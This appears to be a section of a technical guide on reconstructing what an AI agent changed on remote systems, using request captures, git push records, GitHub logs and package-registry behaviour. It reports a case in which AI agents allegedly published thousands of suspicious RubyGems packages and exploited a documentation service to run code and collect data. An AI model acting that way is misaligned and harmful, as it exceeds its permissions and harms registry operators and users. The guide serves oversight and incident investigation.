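A request can fail even when the server returns 200. GraphQL servers commonly return 200 with a list of errors in the body, and JSON-RPC servers often do the same. A GraphQL mutation can contain several changes, and the first can succeed while the second fails. Many APIs for bulk updates return one overall status and a separate result for each item. In a log that keeps status codes but not response bodies, all of these failures would look like successes.

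### Command (d): a POST without an answer

In the session, curl sent the request and gave up after 30 seconds with no response. The request may have been lost on the way to the application, the host may have been too busy to process it, or the host may have created the issue but been slow to reply. Curl receives nothing in all three cases, so neither the agent nor a reader of the capture can tell whether the issue exists. A proxy that decrypts the traffic may still record a 201 Created response that arrives in the 31st second, if it keeps its own connection to the server open after curl disconnects.

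Unknown outcomes are a normal part of using APIs. GitHub ends any API request that takes it more than 10 seconds to process and returns a server error, so a client there would usually get an error before a 30-second limit ran out. The error still doesn't show how far the work had got. In GitHub's *Incident with API Requests* (2026), the company reports nine minutes of timeouts and errors on March 11, during which the rate of server errors peaked at about 5%. If 5% of requests fail independently, a script that sends 40 of them has a chance of

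1 − 0.95^40 ≈ 87%

of getting at least one such error.

An agent often reruns a command that times out. If the first request created issue 88 despite the timeout, the second creates issue 89 with the same text. According to Aprovan Labs' *Create an issue*, a copy of GitHub's description of this request, creating an issue also triggers notifications, so a duplicate alerts people a second time. If the agent rewords the title on its second attempt, the duplicate is harder to find by comparing request bodies.

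For this reason, the standard advises clients not to repeat a non-idempotent request automatically unless they know that repeating it is safe or that the server never applied the first one. It forbids proxies from repeating such requests automatically. But curl's retry option, which (d) doesn't use, repeats a request after a timeout even when the method is POST, so one command could leave two POST requests in the capture and two issues on the code host.

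An idempotency key solves the problem if the server supports it. The client creates a unique value and sends it in a request header. Stripe's *Idempotent requests* explains how the payments company handles these keys in version 1 of its API. Stripe saves the status code and body of its response to the first request with a given key, once it has begun to carry out that request. If a later request has the same key and parameters, Stripe returns the saved response without repeating the work. If the parameters differ, Stripe rejects the request.

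If the code host in (d) worked this way, the agent could safely send the POST again with the same key. The host would return the saved 201 response with the issue's address if the first request had created issue 88, or create the issue now if that request had never arrived. Either way, only one issue would exist, and the response would give the agent its number.

The idempotency key has to stay the same between attempts. If a shell command generates a random key each time it runs, the server treats a rerun as a new request. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* therefore advises storing the key in programs that retry after a restart. Stripe may delete keys after 24 hours, and a request with a deleted key runs as a new one. If the outcome is still unknown by then, Stripe tells its customers to stop retrying and find out what happened. The billing service Chargebee gives a window of only 30 minutes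 in its *Idempotent requests* documentation, so an agent that resumes after an hour could charge a customer twice.

These keys also help someone reading the capture. Two POST requests with the same key should have at most one effect between them, as long as the server supports keys and the second request came within the window. Stripe marks a replayed response with the header `Idempotent-Replayed: true`, which confirms that the repeated request had no further effect. A key in the request isn't enough to confirm this, because a server that doesn't support keys will usually ignore it. The status code for reusing a key with different content also varies. According to http.dev, a draft standard for the request header specifies 422, while Stripe returns 400.

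A saved response can be out of date. Stripe treats the outcome of a request that gets status 500 as indeterminate, but version 1 of its API saves the 500 and returns it to every retry. After an incident, Stripe tries to complete or repair failed operations and notifies the customer's server of any objects this creates, but it doesn't update the saved response. The capture on the agent's side could then contain several identical errors for a payment that exists.

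### Command (e): new values without old ones

The capture of (e) is far more informative than "done" in the transcript. It has 40 entries like these:

```
14:52:03  PATCH  /customers/1041  {"billing_status": "suspended"}  200
14:52:03  PATCH  /customers/1056  {"billing_status": "suspended"}  200
14:52:04  PATCH  /customers/1092  {"billing_status": "active"}     200
```

An investigator can see which customers the script tried to update, the value it sent for each, and whether the API accepted it. This API returns the full record after each change, so the response bodies also contain each customer's other details.

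The capture doesn't include the old values. A PATCH request contains only the fields to change and their new values, and the response describes the record after the change. If customer 1041 was already suspended, the first request changed nothing, but the capture would look the same. The 40 entries therefore prove that the server accepted 40 updates, but fewer than 40 customers may have changed status.

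Other HTTP methods leave the same gap. A PUT request contains the whole new record but not the one it replaces. A DELETE request usually has no body, so unless the server returns the deleted record, the capture shows only its address. The old value can be calculated when a request makes a relative change and the response gives the result. If a request adds 10 to a customer's credit and the response gives a balance of 60, the old balance must have been 50.

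An earlier GET can fill the gap. Suppose the script had fetched each customer's record before changing it:

```
14:52:03  GET    /customers/1041  200  ETag "a7"  {"billing_status": "active", ...}
14:52:03  PATCH  /customers/1041  200             {"billing_status": "suspended"}
```

The capture would now show that customer 1041 went from active to suspended. The GET could also come from outside the script. If the agent had listed the customers with curl ten minutes earlier, that response would contain the old values, although someone else could have changed a record in the meantime.

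The version tag can rule out a change by someone else between the GET and the PATCH. A client can send the tag from the GET back with the PATCH, in an `If-Match` header, and the server then makes the change only if the record still has that tag. If the PATCH for customer 1041 had included `If-Match: "a7"` and the API had accepted it, the customer's status immediately before the change would have been "active". If someone had changed the record first, the API would have refused the PATCH with HTTP status 412. Programmers normally use this header to avoid overwriting each other's work, but it also makes the capture better evidence of what the PATCH changed.

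A recorder that follows the method rule would discard this evidence. Cloudflare's example logs only requests that aren't GETs, and an operator who wants to save space would drop the response bodies of GETs first. For hosts where an agent can change records, those bodies are worth keeping for at least as long as the PATCH entries. An operator could also have the proxy fetch each record just before it forwards a change. That would double the number of requests in (e) and require a token with permission to read the records, but the log would contain the old values even when the script never fetched them.

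## What did a git push change?

A push request contains both the old and new values of the branch, so a capture of (b) can show more than a capture of (e). Reading the request takes some knowledge of how Git stores a project's history.

A commit records the state of the project's files, an author, a message and the identifiers of its parents, which are the commits it builds on. Git calculates the commit's own identifier by hashing all of this, normally with SHA-1, which gives 40 hexadecimal digits. Any change to a commit or its history therefore produces a different identifier. A ref is a name that points to a commit. Branches have refs like `refs/heads/main`, and tags, which usually mark releases, have refs like `refs/tags/v2.3.1`. A push sends the server any commits and files it lacks, along with a list of refs to create, move or delete.

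### The push in (b), request by request

Over HTTPS, a push normally takes two requests, which Git's protocol documentation describes. The first is a GET for the server's refs:

```
GET /acme/widgets.git/info/refs?service=git-receive-pack
```

The response lists the repository's branches and tags, each with the identifier it points to. The client compares this list with its own copy and works out what to send. It then sends a POST to `/acme/widgets.git/git-receive-pack`. The body has one command line for each ref the push should change, then the marker `0000`, then a packfile. For (b), with invented identifiers, it would start like this:

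```
00744f1c0a9e2b7d63585ac1e0f49d2b8c7713a6e5d0 b82e6d1f07c94a3be5f01d286c7a9b34d15e80f2 refs/heads/main\0 report-status
0000
PACK...
```

| Part of the command line | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `0074` | The line's length in hexadecimal: 116 bytes, including these four characters |
| `4f1c0a9e…` | Old identifier: the commit that `main` pointed to, taken from the first response |
| `b82e6d1f…` | New identifier: the commit that `main` should point to |
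| `refs/heads/main` | The ref to change |
| `\0` | A zero byte, which separates the command from the client's options on the first line |
| `report-status` | An option that requests a result for each ref (real clients list several more) |

The client sends 40 zeros as the old identifier to create a ref, or as the new identifier to delete one. The packfile is a compressed bundle of the commits and file contents that the server doesn't have yet. It can be empty, for example when a new tag points to a commit already on the server. A push that only deletes refs has no packfile.

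The server unpacks the data, checks that each ref still has the old identifier, runs any checks the repository's owner has set up, and then moves the refs. It reports `unpack ok` if the data arrived intact, followed by `ok` or `ng` (no good) for each ref. In the example in Git's documentation, one push tries to update two branches, and the server accepts the change to `debug` but rejects the one to `master`. As with GraphQL, the HTTP status can be 200 even if the server refused every ref, so the reader needs the report in the response body.

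The server checks the old identifier on every push, so if the report for (b) contains `ok refs/heads/main`, `main` pointed to 4f1c0a9e immediately before the push and to b82e6d1f immediately after it. An `If-Match` header could have provided the same kind of check for (e).

An unknown outcome is also easier to resolve than in (d). If the response to a push never arrives, the agent can run the command again. The second attempt starts with a GET that fetches the current refs. If `main` already points to b82e6d1f, the client has nothing left to send, and the capture of that GET confirms that the first push worked.

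The method rule from the previous section works badly for Git because downloading commits also takes a POST, so the path is a better guide. A POST to `git-upload-pack` fetches from the server, despite the name, and a POST to `git-receive-pack` pushes to it. If a capture contains the GET for `git-receive-pack` but no POST, the push stopped before it could change anything, perhaps because the client refused to overwrite someone else's commits.

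### Four records of the same push

For (b), the connection log has the code host's address, the times and the byte counts, and a proxy's CONNECT entry has the host's name. Neither shows the repository. simedw mentions this limit of firewalls, which can't distinguish a push to a public repository from a push to a private one. Pushing a company's unreleased code to a private repository would be ordinary work, but pushing it to a public one would be a leak. A request capture has the repository in the path, though the reader still has to look up whether the repository was public at the time.

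If the agent had pushed over SSH, the client would have logged in to the code host and started `git-receive-pack '/acme/widgets.git'` there, as Git's *pack-protocol* explains. The command lines, packfile and report are the same as over HTTPS, but these and the repository's name all travel inside the SSH connection. A recorder on the network gets the host, port 22, the times and the number of bytes.

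| Record of the push | What it contains | Ordinary or forced? | Deleted branch? | New tag? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connection log | Addresses, times, bytes | No | No | No |
| CONNECT entry | Host name, port, time | No | No | No |
| Request capture over HTTPS | Repository, refs, old and new identifiers, new commits, result | Usually | Yes | Yes |
| SSH push, recorded on the network | Addresses, port 22, times, bytes | No | No | No |

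The number of bytes transferred is a poor clue to what a push did. To delete a branch, the client sends one ref-update command and no packfile, but it first receives the whole list of refs, which is roughly 300 KB before compression for a repository with 5,000 branches and tags. In a connection log, the deletion would look like a small download.

Even a full capture doesn't directly show whether a push was forced. In an ordinary push, called a fast-forward, the new commit descends from the old one, so the branch only gains commits. In a forced push, the new commit doesn't descend from the old one, and the branch loses some commits. The `--force` option mainly turns off a check in the client, and the line the client sends to update the branch has no field that marks the push as forced.

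The reader therefore has to trace the new commit's parents. If b82e6d1f has 4f1c0a9e as its parent, or reaches it through other commits in the packfile, the push was ordinary. If the chain leads to another commit already on the server, the reader needs a copy of the repository to follow it further. A forced push that only moves the branch back to an earlier commit has an empty packfile, so the capture alone can't show that the push was forced.

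The agent's transcript may be quicker to check. Git prints "forced update" beside a branch that has lost commits, unless the agent used the quiet option or discarded the output. Seeing `--force` in the command is weaker evidence, because a forced push that is also a fast-forward removes no commits.

For pushes over SSH, the best place to record is the agent's own machine. If the environment variable `GIT_TRACE_PACKET` is set to a file path, Git writes the command lines and the server's report to that file but leaves out the packfile. Any command can unset the variable, so a missing trace doesn't prove that no push took place.

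### Pointing the branch back after a forced push

Suppose the push in (b) had been forced. That morning a colleague had pushed commit 4f1c0a9e, which the agent never fetched. The agent built its own commit, b82e6d1f, on the one before, 9a03d7c2, and overwrote `main`:

```
before   9a03d7c2 <- 4f1c0a9e    main points to 4f1c0a9e
after    9a03d7c2 <- b82e6d1f    main points to b82e6d1f
```

The colleague's work is no longer on the branch, but the captured command line still contains its identifier. Anyone who has permission to force a push and a copy of both commits can put it back:

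```
git push --force-with-lease=main:b82e6d1f origin 4f1c0a9e:refs/heads/main
```

The first part of the command lets the push succeed only if `main` still points to the agent's commit, b82e6d1f. If someone has since pushed more work on top of that commit, moving the branch back would discard their work too, and merging the colleague's commit into the current branch is the better repair. Otherwise, the branch is now back where it was before the agent's push, and someone can re-apply the agent's change on top of 4f1c0a9e if it is worth keeping.

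This makes a push the best case for an outbound record. Unlike in (e), the request includes the old value, the server has checked it, and it is only 40 characters long.

But the identifier does not contain the commit's contents. The packfile contains only what the agent added, so the capture does not include the colleague's files, and deleting a branch sends no packfile. Restoring the lost commit depends on someone still having a copy, and the obvious place to look is the colleague's own clone (a full copy of the repository). The identifier can be used to check that a recovered commit is the right one, because a commit with different content or history would have a different hash.

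The host may have a copy as well. A commit that no ref leads to is called unreachable, and hosts don't usually delete such commits straight away. GitHub's *Removing sensitive data from a repository* warns that after a forced push, the old commits may remain accessible in clones and forks (copies of the repository under other accounts), through pull requests that refer to them, and on GitHub's website to anyone who has the identifier. It gives no date for their removal. GitHub's support staff can remove them by running garbage collection, which deletes unreachable data, but they do this only for sensitive data when changing the affected passwords or tokens wouldn't be enough. One reason old commits stay accessible, according to GitGuardian's *Demystifying GitHub Cached Views*, is that GitHub stores the commits of a repository and all its forks together, with separate refs for each, so a commit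 removed from one stays visible across the whole group.

If no clone has the lost commit, the investigator can try to create a branch at the old identifier through GitHub's API and then fetch that branch. This should work as long as GitHub still has the commit, but GitHub doesn't promise to keep it. A company that runs a plain Git server has less time, because Git's clean-up can by default delete unreachable data once it is two weeks old. Giving a lost commit a ref is therefore worth doing as soon as someone notices the forced push, even before deciding what to do with `main`.

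### What moving the ref back doesn't undo

Other people may have copied the unwanted commits in the meantime. GitHub can't remove anything from its users' clones, and it warns that after someone rewrites a repository's history, a colleague who still has the old version can bring the removed commits back by running `git pull` and then `git push`. The same can happen after someone repairs an agent's bad push, so everyone who fetched the branch in between needs to know about the repair.

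A push often starts other programs. Many teams have a build service that tests each new commit on `main`, and some teams deploy it to customers without further approval. RWX's *GitHub Push Trigger* lists what one such service receives from GitHub: the ref, the latest commit's identifier and message, the account that pushed, and the address for cloning the repository. The build runs on the service's machines, so its connections don't appear in the outbound log of the agent's machine, even if it published a package or changed a production database. Moving `main` back is another push, so it may start another build and deploy the earlier code, but it doesn't restore data that the first deployment changed.

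On GitHub, a commit with "Fixes #88" in its message also closes issue 88 when it reaches the default branch, usually `main`. The issue stays closed even if the branch is moved back. People who follow the project may also have received emails about the push or the closed issue, and nobody can recall those.

Secrets are the most urgent case. If the agent committed an access token by mistake, GitHub advises revoking or replacing it first, and says this may be enough to solve the problem. Rewriting the history can draw attention to the secret, because people with an older clone can compare it with the new history and quickly find what is missing. Forced pushes are also easy to look up on GitHub's website. When GitHub introduced this feature, a developer quoted by DevClass objected that strangers would now be able to see API keys that people had committed by accident and removed with a forced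 push.

The boundary between public and private repositories doesn't fully protect deleted data either. Truffle Security's *Anyone can access deleted and private repo data on GitHub* describes how the company reported such access to GitHub, then found that GitHub had designed and documented it that way. A token that has reached a repository outsiders can read should be treated as compromised.

### The host's records of a push

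GitHub keeps several records of a push, and they overlap less than one would expect. The most convenient is the activity view, which shows direct pushes, merged pull requests, forced pushes, and the creation and deletion of branches, according to GitHub's *Using the activity view to see changes to a repository*. Users can filter the list by branch, user, time and type, and compare the repository before and after each change. GitHub's *View repository pushes on the new activity view* (2023) announced that everyone with read access could see the list. Before then, they had to contact GitHub's support staff to view pushes. The API returns the same entries, each with the ref, the identifiers before and after, the time, the type and the account, according to Docs.rs' *openapi-github 0.1.0*.

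The activity view labels forced pushes, which the capture doesn't identify. It also provides the old identifier if the agent pushed over SSH and nobody saved a trace or the command's output. It doesn't cover tags, but GitHub's events API does, with one event type for pushes and others for creating or deleting a branch or tag. A push event includes the ref and the identifiers before and after the push, named `before` and `head`, but it has no field for force. The events go back only about 30 days, so they are useful only if the investigation starts promptly.

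Both records identify the account that pushed, which is often the developer's own account if the agent used the developer's credentials. The author's name inside a commit is even less reliable, because the client supplies it. An organisation needs its audit log to find out which credential the agent used. GitHub's *Audit log events for your enterprise* lists the fields of a `git.push` entry, which include the account, a hash of the token, the client program, whether the repository was public, and whether the push used SSH or HTTPS. If the company gives each agent its own token, the hash distinguishes the agent's pushes from the developer's. Unlike many other types of audit entry, `git.push` has no field that marks the actor as an agent.

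The `git.push` entry also has no ref or commit identifiers. The audit log can show that a particular token pushed to a repository, and the activity view can show that `main` moved from 4f1c0a9e to b82e6d1f. A reader has to match the two entries by account, repository and time, and the match may be uncertain if several agents push to the same repository within a minute.

GitHub keeps Git events in the audit log for only seven days, compared with 180 days for most other events, according to its *Reviewing the audit log for your organization*. Git events don't appear on the log's web page, so an owner has to export them, fetch them through the API or have them streamed to another system. The API requires GitHub's Enterprise Cloud plan. A company that discovers a bad push after two weeks can probably still find the old identifier, but it will have lost the link to the token unless it saved the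 log entries.

| GitHub's record | Who can read it | Ref, old and new identifiers | Marks forced pushes | Identifies the sender by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity view | Anyone with read access | Yes | Yes | Account |
| Push event | Anyone with read access | Yes | No | Account |
| Organisation audit log | The organisation's owners | No | No | Account, token, client program |
| Push log (self-hosted version) | Site administrators | Yes | Yes | Account, IP address, client program |

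The last row applies to companies that run GitHub's software on their own servers. GitHub's *Viewing push logs* describes a single entry that combines most of the information in the other records. An administrator can also use the IP address to match the push to a line in the outbound log.

A push certificate is stronger evidence but less common. If the server supports it, the client can sign the command lines, along with its identity, the repository's address and a one-time value from the server that prevents reuse. The signature covers the old and new identifiers, so the certificate proves what the holder of the signing key requested. If the agent can use the developer's key, the certificate doesn't show whether the agent or the developer made the request.

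### Changing a branch without a push

An agent can also move a branch through the host's API with an ordinary curl command. To create a ref on GitHub, it sends a POST with the new ref's name and a commit identifier. To move an existing one, it sends a PATCH like this:

```
PATCH /repos/acme/widgets/git/refs/heads/main
{"sha": "b82e6d1f07c94a3be5f01d286c7a9b34d15e80f2", "force": true}
```

Unlike a push, a request to update a branch through GitHub's API shows whether the agent was prepared to overwrite commits. The request body has a `force` field, which is false unless the client sets it. But the body lacks the branch's old identifier, which a push includes. If the agent didn't look up the branch first, an investigator has to get the old value elsewhere, for example from GitHub's activity view or someone's clone.

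Searching the audit log for `git.push` won't find such a change, because GitHub leaves out Git events that start in the web browser or through its APIs. A more common example is merging a pull request through the API, which can also add commits to `main` without any `git push` in the transcript. An organisation can log API requests too, but it has to turn that on beforehand. On the agent's side, a reviewer who checks only requests to `git-receive-pack` would also miss these changes, so the search needs to include POST, PUT and PATCH requests to the host's API.

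## What did publishing a package change?

Command (c) added version 2.3.1 of the company's package to the npm registry. It did not overwrite an earlier version, because npm refuses an upload if that name and version already exist. But other people's machines could now download and run the new version, often without anyone there choosing to.

A registry stores each version of a package as an archive file. Developers account for only some of the downloads, because build services often reinstall all of a project's dependencies for each test run and mirrors copy whole registries. The Python Package Index (PyPI), the main registry for Python, served 2.56 trillion requests in 2025, or about 81,000 a second, according to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook.

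A project normally specifies a range of versions. With `^2.3.0`, for example, npm accepts any later version below 3.0.0, so a new install a minute after (c) could install 2.3.1. A lock file prevents this by recording the exact versions, and usually the hashes, from an earlier install.

### The upload request

The table compares npm and PyPI with crates.io, the registry for the Rust language. Rust programmers call a package a crate, and their package manager is Cargo.

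| | npm | PyPI | crates.io |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | PUT to the package's name on `registry.npmjs.org` | POST to `upload.pypi.org/legacy/` | PUT to `crates.io/api/v1/crates/new` |
| Body | One JSON document with the metadata and the archive | A form with the metadata and one file | The metadata as JSON, then the archive, each preceded by its length |
| Hashes in the request | SHA-1 and SHA-512 | At least one of MD5, SHA-256 and BLAKE2b | None |
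| Do installs use the same host? | Yes | No | Normally not |

Publishing a release on PyPI can take several requests. According to PyPI's *Upload API*, each request uploads one file, and the first file of a new version creates the release. A Python library with a source archive and builds for five platforms therefore needs six POST requests, and the release exists even if the last five fail. Owners can also add files later, but since July 2026 PyPI has rejected new files for releases older than 14 days, so that an attacker with a stolen token can't add malware to a version that people have trusted for years. PyPI's *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026) reports that only 56 of the 15,000 most popular packages had added a build for Python 3.14 to a release more than 14 days old.

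A successful response to an npm upload shows that version 2.3.1 didn't exist before, because npm rejects versions that already exist. For the same reason, an agent that never receives a response can run `npm publish` again without creating a duplicate. If npm returns an error that the version already exists, an upload went through, but someone else may have sent it, so the agent should compare the hashes.

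A success response from crates.io proves slightly less because, according to Rust's *Web API*, a registry may respond before it has added the new version to its index, the list that Cargo reads to find versions. Cargo then checks the index briefly and prints a warning if the version doesn't appear. As with GraphQL, a response with status 200 can contain an error, which Cargo displays.

A registry may also delay the release of an upload it has accepted. devtake mentions GitHub's plan for staged publishing on npm, which would add a review period before release. The upload response would then show only that the version had been queued.

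### Command (c) in a request capture

Packagecloud describes npm's upload as a PUT request, and GitLab, whose own registry accepts npm packages, gives an example of the body. With invented values and most fields left out, a capture of (c) might look like this:

```
PUT /acme-widgets HTTP/1.1
Host: registry.npmjs.org
Authorization: [removed]

{"name": "acme-widgets",
 "dist-tags": {"latest": "2.3.1"},
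 "versions": {"2.3.1": {"dist": {"integrity": "sha512-q0T7...",
                                 "shasum": "5be1..."}}},
 "_attachments": {"acme-widgets-2.3.1.tgz":
     {"data": "H4sIAAAA...", "length": 43180}}}
```

The `data` field contains the whole archive in base64, so an investigator can decode it and see exactly what the company released. The archive may differ from the commits that the agent pushed five minutes earlier in (b), because npm packs files from the agent's working folder. That folder can include uncommitted changes or a settings file with a password in it.

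If the recorder didn't keep the archive, an investigator can still use its hash to compare it with the intended release. Since version 5, npm has sent a SHA-1 and a SHA-512 hash of the archive with each upload. If the company builds the package from the commit it meant to release and the SHA-512 hash of the result matches the one in the capture, the two archives are identical. An investigator who has the archive should calculate the hash from it, because the `integrity` field is only what the client sent.

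A mismatch is harder to interpret. npm gives every file in an archive the same fixed date, so packing unchanged files again with the same version of npm should produce the same hash. Many other build tools store the current time, so their output differs with each build even if the code is the same. The investigator has to unpack both archives and compare the files.

The upload in (c) also moved the package's existing `latest` tag to 2.3.1. This tag decides which version people get if they don't ask for a particular one. The request contains only the new value, but npm 11 and later fetch the package's existing versions before publishing with the default tag, so the capture may contain the old value in the response to that GET. The company could then point `latest` back to 2.3.0 with `npm dist-tag`, which would stop most new installs of 2.3.1 without deleting anything.

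Deprecating a version sends a PUT to the same address as publishing one, with the package's metadata but no archive, so a PUT should count as a new version only if it contains `_attachments`.

### Command (c) in a connection log

The connection log has one line for (c), with 64,300 bytes sent to the address that also served the install in (a). Base64 turns every three bytes into four characters, so the archive can't have been larger than

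64,300 × 3/4 ≈ 48,200 bytes

and was probably a few kilobytes smaller, because the total includes the handshake and the metadata. If the company's own build of 2.3.1 is 43 KB, the log is consistent with an upload of that file, but also with any other archive of similar size. With a very small package, even the direction of the traffic is a poor guide, because npm's audit also uploads a few kilobytes to the registry during an ordinary install.

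The host name is more useful for the other registries. Python's installer, pip, downloads from `pypi.org` and a separate file host, so a CONNECT entry for `upload.pypi.org` is good evidence that someone at least tried to publish. By default, Cargo reads its index and downloads crates from hosts other than `crates.io`, so a connection to `crates.io` suggests a publish, a yank or another web API call, although it could be a harmless search.

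### Container tags and digests

A container image is a program packaged together with the files it needs to run. Companies often deploy their software in this form, so an agent that maintains a service may push images instead of packages. The client first uploads the image's layers, which are archives of files, and then a manifest, a short document that lists the hash of each layer:

```
PUT /v2/acme/widgets/manifests/latest
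```

The image's digest is the SHA-256 hash of this manifest. Changing a layer changes the layer's hash, which changes the manifest and the digest, so a digest always identifies the same content. `latest` is a tag, which is a name that points to a digest. By default, most registries let anyone with write access point a tag to a different digest.

If the agent pushes to an existing tag, the request contains the new manifest but not the old digest, which is the same gap as in the capture for (e). The old image often stays in the registry without a tag, and someone who can find its digest, perhaps in a deployment log or on a machine still running the image, can point the tag back to it. It is easier to record the tag's digest before each push, or to use a registry that can lock tags.

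Upload size can also be misleading. The client skips any layer the registry already has, so a few kilobytes are enough to point `latest` at a completely different image. A server that requests the image by tag will run the new one after its next download, while a server that requests it by digest is unaffected.

The same weakness affects other names that someone can point to different content. PyPI attributes the compromise of two popular Python packages, LiteLLM and Telnyx, to a "mutable reference" to a security scanner that both projects ran in their builds.

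### Withdrawing a version

| | npm | PyPI | crates.io |
|---|---|---|---|
| When an owner can delete | Within 72 hours if no other public package depends on it; after that, only if it also has fewer than 300 downloads in the past week and a single owner | At any time | Only a whole crate: within 72 hours, or later if it has one owner, no dependents and fewer than 500 downloads for each month since publication |
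| Milder option | Deprecation, which shows a warning at each download | Yanking, which makes installers skip a release unless it is the only match for an exact version | Yanking, which makes Cargo skip a version unless a lock file already lists it |
| Reuse of the version or file name | Never | Never for a file name, but anyone can take the name of a deleted project | Nobody can overwrite a version, and a yanked one stays taken |
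| Existing users | Keep their copies; new downloads work after deprecation but not after deletion | Keep their copies; exact versions still install after a yank but not after deletion | Keep their copies; lock files and direct downloads still work after a yank |

For (c), the first thing to find out is whether any other public package depends on `acme-widgets`. If one does, npm won't let the company unpublish it, and recommends deprecation instead. This means strangers' packages can stop an owner from removing their own. *PEP 763* (Woodruff and Challande, 2024) describes an npm package named `everything`, which depended on every public package in the registry and so blocked all of them from deletion.

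If the company unpublishes 2.3.1, it can't restore that version or reuse its number, so the corrected release has to be 2.3.2. Blocking reuse protects users, because a version number they have already checked can't later refer to different code.

PyPI is much more permissive about deletion. Woodruff and Challande proposed a 72-hour limit on it after several maintainers had broken other people's software by deleting old releases. In June 2024, for example, the owners of PySimpleGUI, which had about 25,000 downloads a day, removed nearly all earlier versions. Woodruff and Challande withdrew the proposal in September 2025 because participants in the discussion concluded that PyPI's usage policies didn't belong in the standards process.

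Deleting a PyPI project is risky because anyone can then register its name. PyPI's *Common questions* states that nobody can reuse a file name, even after the project is deleted and recreated. Software that requests an exact old version would therefore normally get an error, but software that requests the newest version could install whatever the new owner publishes. The same page describes deletion as irreversible "without exception", though Woodruff and Challande report that PyPI's administrators restored a deleted project, atomicwrites, in 2022. An agent cleaning up after a bad release should yank it rather than delete the project. PyPI's *Yanking* notes that a yank applies to a whole release and can include a reason, which users see.

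On crates.io, owners can delete a crate under the conditions in the table, as Bieniek (2025) announced in *crates.io*, but a widely used crate will rarely meet them. Rust's *Publishing on crates.io* is therefore slightly out of date in warning that a publish is permanent and that nobody can delete the code. Withdrawing a version, called a yank, only sets a mark in the index, but it can look more drastic in a capture because Cargo sends it as a DELETE request. A PUT request to a similar address removes the mark.

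Deletion also destroys evidence. Woodruff and Challande point out that deletion makes it hard to tell a well-meaning maintainer from an attacker covering their tracks. A company that captured the upload still has the archive after the registry removes it.

### Copies that a withdrawal doesn't reach

Within seconds of an upload, copies may exist on machines the registry doesn't run. npm's *Oh no! I accidentally published private data to the public registry!*, an older post, describes several thousand mirrors that received each new public package within two or three seconds. When an owner unpublishes a package, npm notifies the mirrors but can't make them delete their copies. Companies also run private caches so that builds don't depend on a public registry, and a cache can keep supplying a deleted version for months.

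A secret in the archive therefore needs to be revoked as urgently as one in a pushed commit. Rust's *cargo-yank(1)* warns that nobody can tell whether someone has copied leaked credentials.

Lock files also keep old versions in use. A project that installed 2.3.1 an hour after (c) may have saved that version in its lock file, and later installs will then request it even after the company has moved `latest` back. Deprecation only adds a warning, which might go unread if the install runs in a build service.

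Withdrawing a package also doesn't undo anything its code has already done, such as copying a password or changing a database. Even with install scripts blocked, that code runs when a program loads the package.

Some uploads leave a permanent entry in a public transparency log. On npm, a build service can attach provenance to a package, a signed statement that links the archive's hash to a repository, a commit and a build. PyPI accepts similar statements, called attestations, and rejects an upload if it can't verify all of them. Sigstore, an open-source signing project, runs a public log for such statements. The log combines the hashes of its entries in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until a single value is left:

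parent = H(left, right)

The operator signs this final value, the root. Proving that an entry is in a log of n entries takes about log₂ n hashes, or 30 for a billion entries. If the operator removed an entry, the root would no longer match the roots that outside observers have saved. The entry for a bad release therefore stays in the log after the registry has deleted the package. The entry contains hashes and identities but not the code, so it can be used to confirm which archive a build produced but not to recover that archive.

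Command (c) would probably leave no such entry. npm creates provenance only in certain build services, and the agent published from its own machine.

### TanStack: 84 versions in six minutes

On May 11, 2026, attackers published malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a family of open-source JavaScript libraries. According to InfoQ (2026), 84 versions appeared between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC. The malware searched developers' machines and build systems for credentials.

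The attackers didn't have TanStack's npm password or a stolen npm token. They used the project's build system, GitHub Actions, which runs a project's tests and releases on GitHub's machines. Tenable's *CVE-2026-45321* describes three steps:

1. A workflow (a list of build steps) ran code from an outsider's pull request with more permissions than it should have had.
2. That code put altered files in a cache that the release workflow also used.
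3. When the release workflow ran, the altered files read a short-lived identity token from the machine's memory. npm accepted this token as proof that the upload came from TanStack's own release process.

According to devtake's account of TanStack's postmortem, the malware broke the project's tests, so the workflow skipped its normal publishing step. Someone who checked only that step in the workflow's log would have concluded that the run had published nothing. A capture of the build machine's outbound requests would have contained the uploads, because they had to reach npm to take effect.

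The npm registry shows which versions were published, with the time and hash of each, so anyone could check the six-minute window and compare an installed file with the malicious ones. The malicious versions had valid provenance that correctly identified the build system, because the attackers had used the real release process. But the provenance couldn't show whether TanStack's maintainers had wanted the release.

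TanStack had no alert of its own and learned of the attack from a third party. It couldn't unpublish the affected versions because other packages depended on them, so the archives remained available for hours. TanStack deprecated the versions, reported them to npm and replaced its credentials. It also advised everyone who had installed an affected version that day to replace their credentials, including those for cloud services, GitHub and SSH, according to traeai's repost of the postmortem.

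A download count wouldn't show how many machines ran the malware. Mirrors and security scanners download packages without running them, and a company's cache can supply hundreds of machines from a single download.

### RubyGems: packages traced to OpenAI's agents

A day after the TanStack attack, the security team of RubyGems, the Ruby package registry, reported hundreds of suspicious packages and paused new registrations. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agents Linked to RubyGems Campaign That Gained RCE on RubyDoc Servers* (2026) puts the total at more than 2,000. Four months later, three researchers concluded that AI agents from OpenAI had very likely published them. Kovacs's *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack* (2026) says OpenAI was investigating the researchers' report in mid-September.

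The researchers worked from the packages, and Willison (2026) lists their evidence in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*. Many packages had "oai" in the name, author field or email address, and the code looked like a language model's work. The packages also fetched files similar to those in an earlier incident, using similar tricks, and OpenAI had confirmed that its agents caused that incident. Willison finds this similarity the most convincing evidence. It is stronger than the names, since an uploader can type anything into an author field. A capture of the agents' uploads would have been better evidence than any of these, because the researchers could have matched the hash of a captured archive to a package on RubyGems.

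Even that capture would have missed part of what the packages did. RubyDoc.info, a separate site, builds documentation for Ruby packages on its own servers. Many of the uploaded packages exploited this build to run code there and collect public data from UK government websites. The requests to those websites came from RubyDoc.info's servers, so the agents' outbound record would have contained the uploads to RubyGems but not these requests.

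## How are the records checked against the remote system's own account?

The researchers who traced the RubyGems packages could study what the registry had received, but they had no record of what the agents had sent. A company investigating its own agent usually has a record of what the agent sent, but not of what the remote system received. Reconciliation compares the two records. It can confirm a change, settle an unknown outcome, or reveal a change missing from the outbound record.

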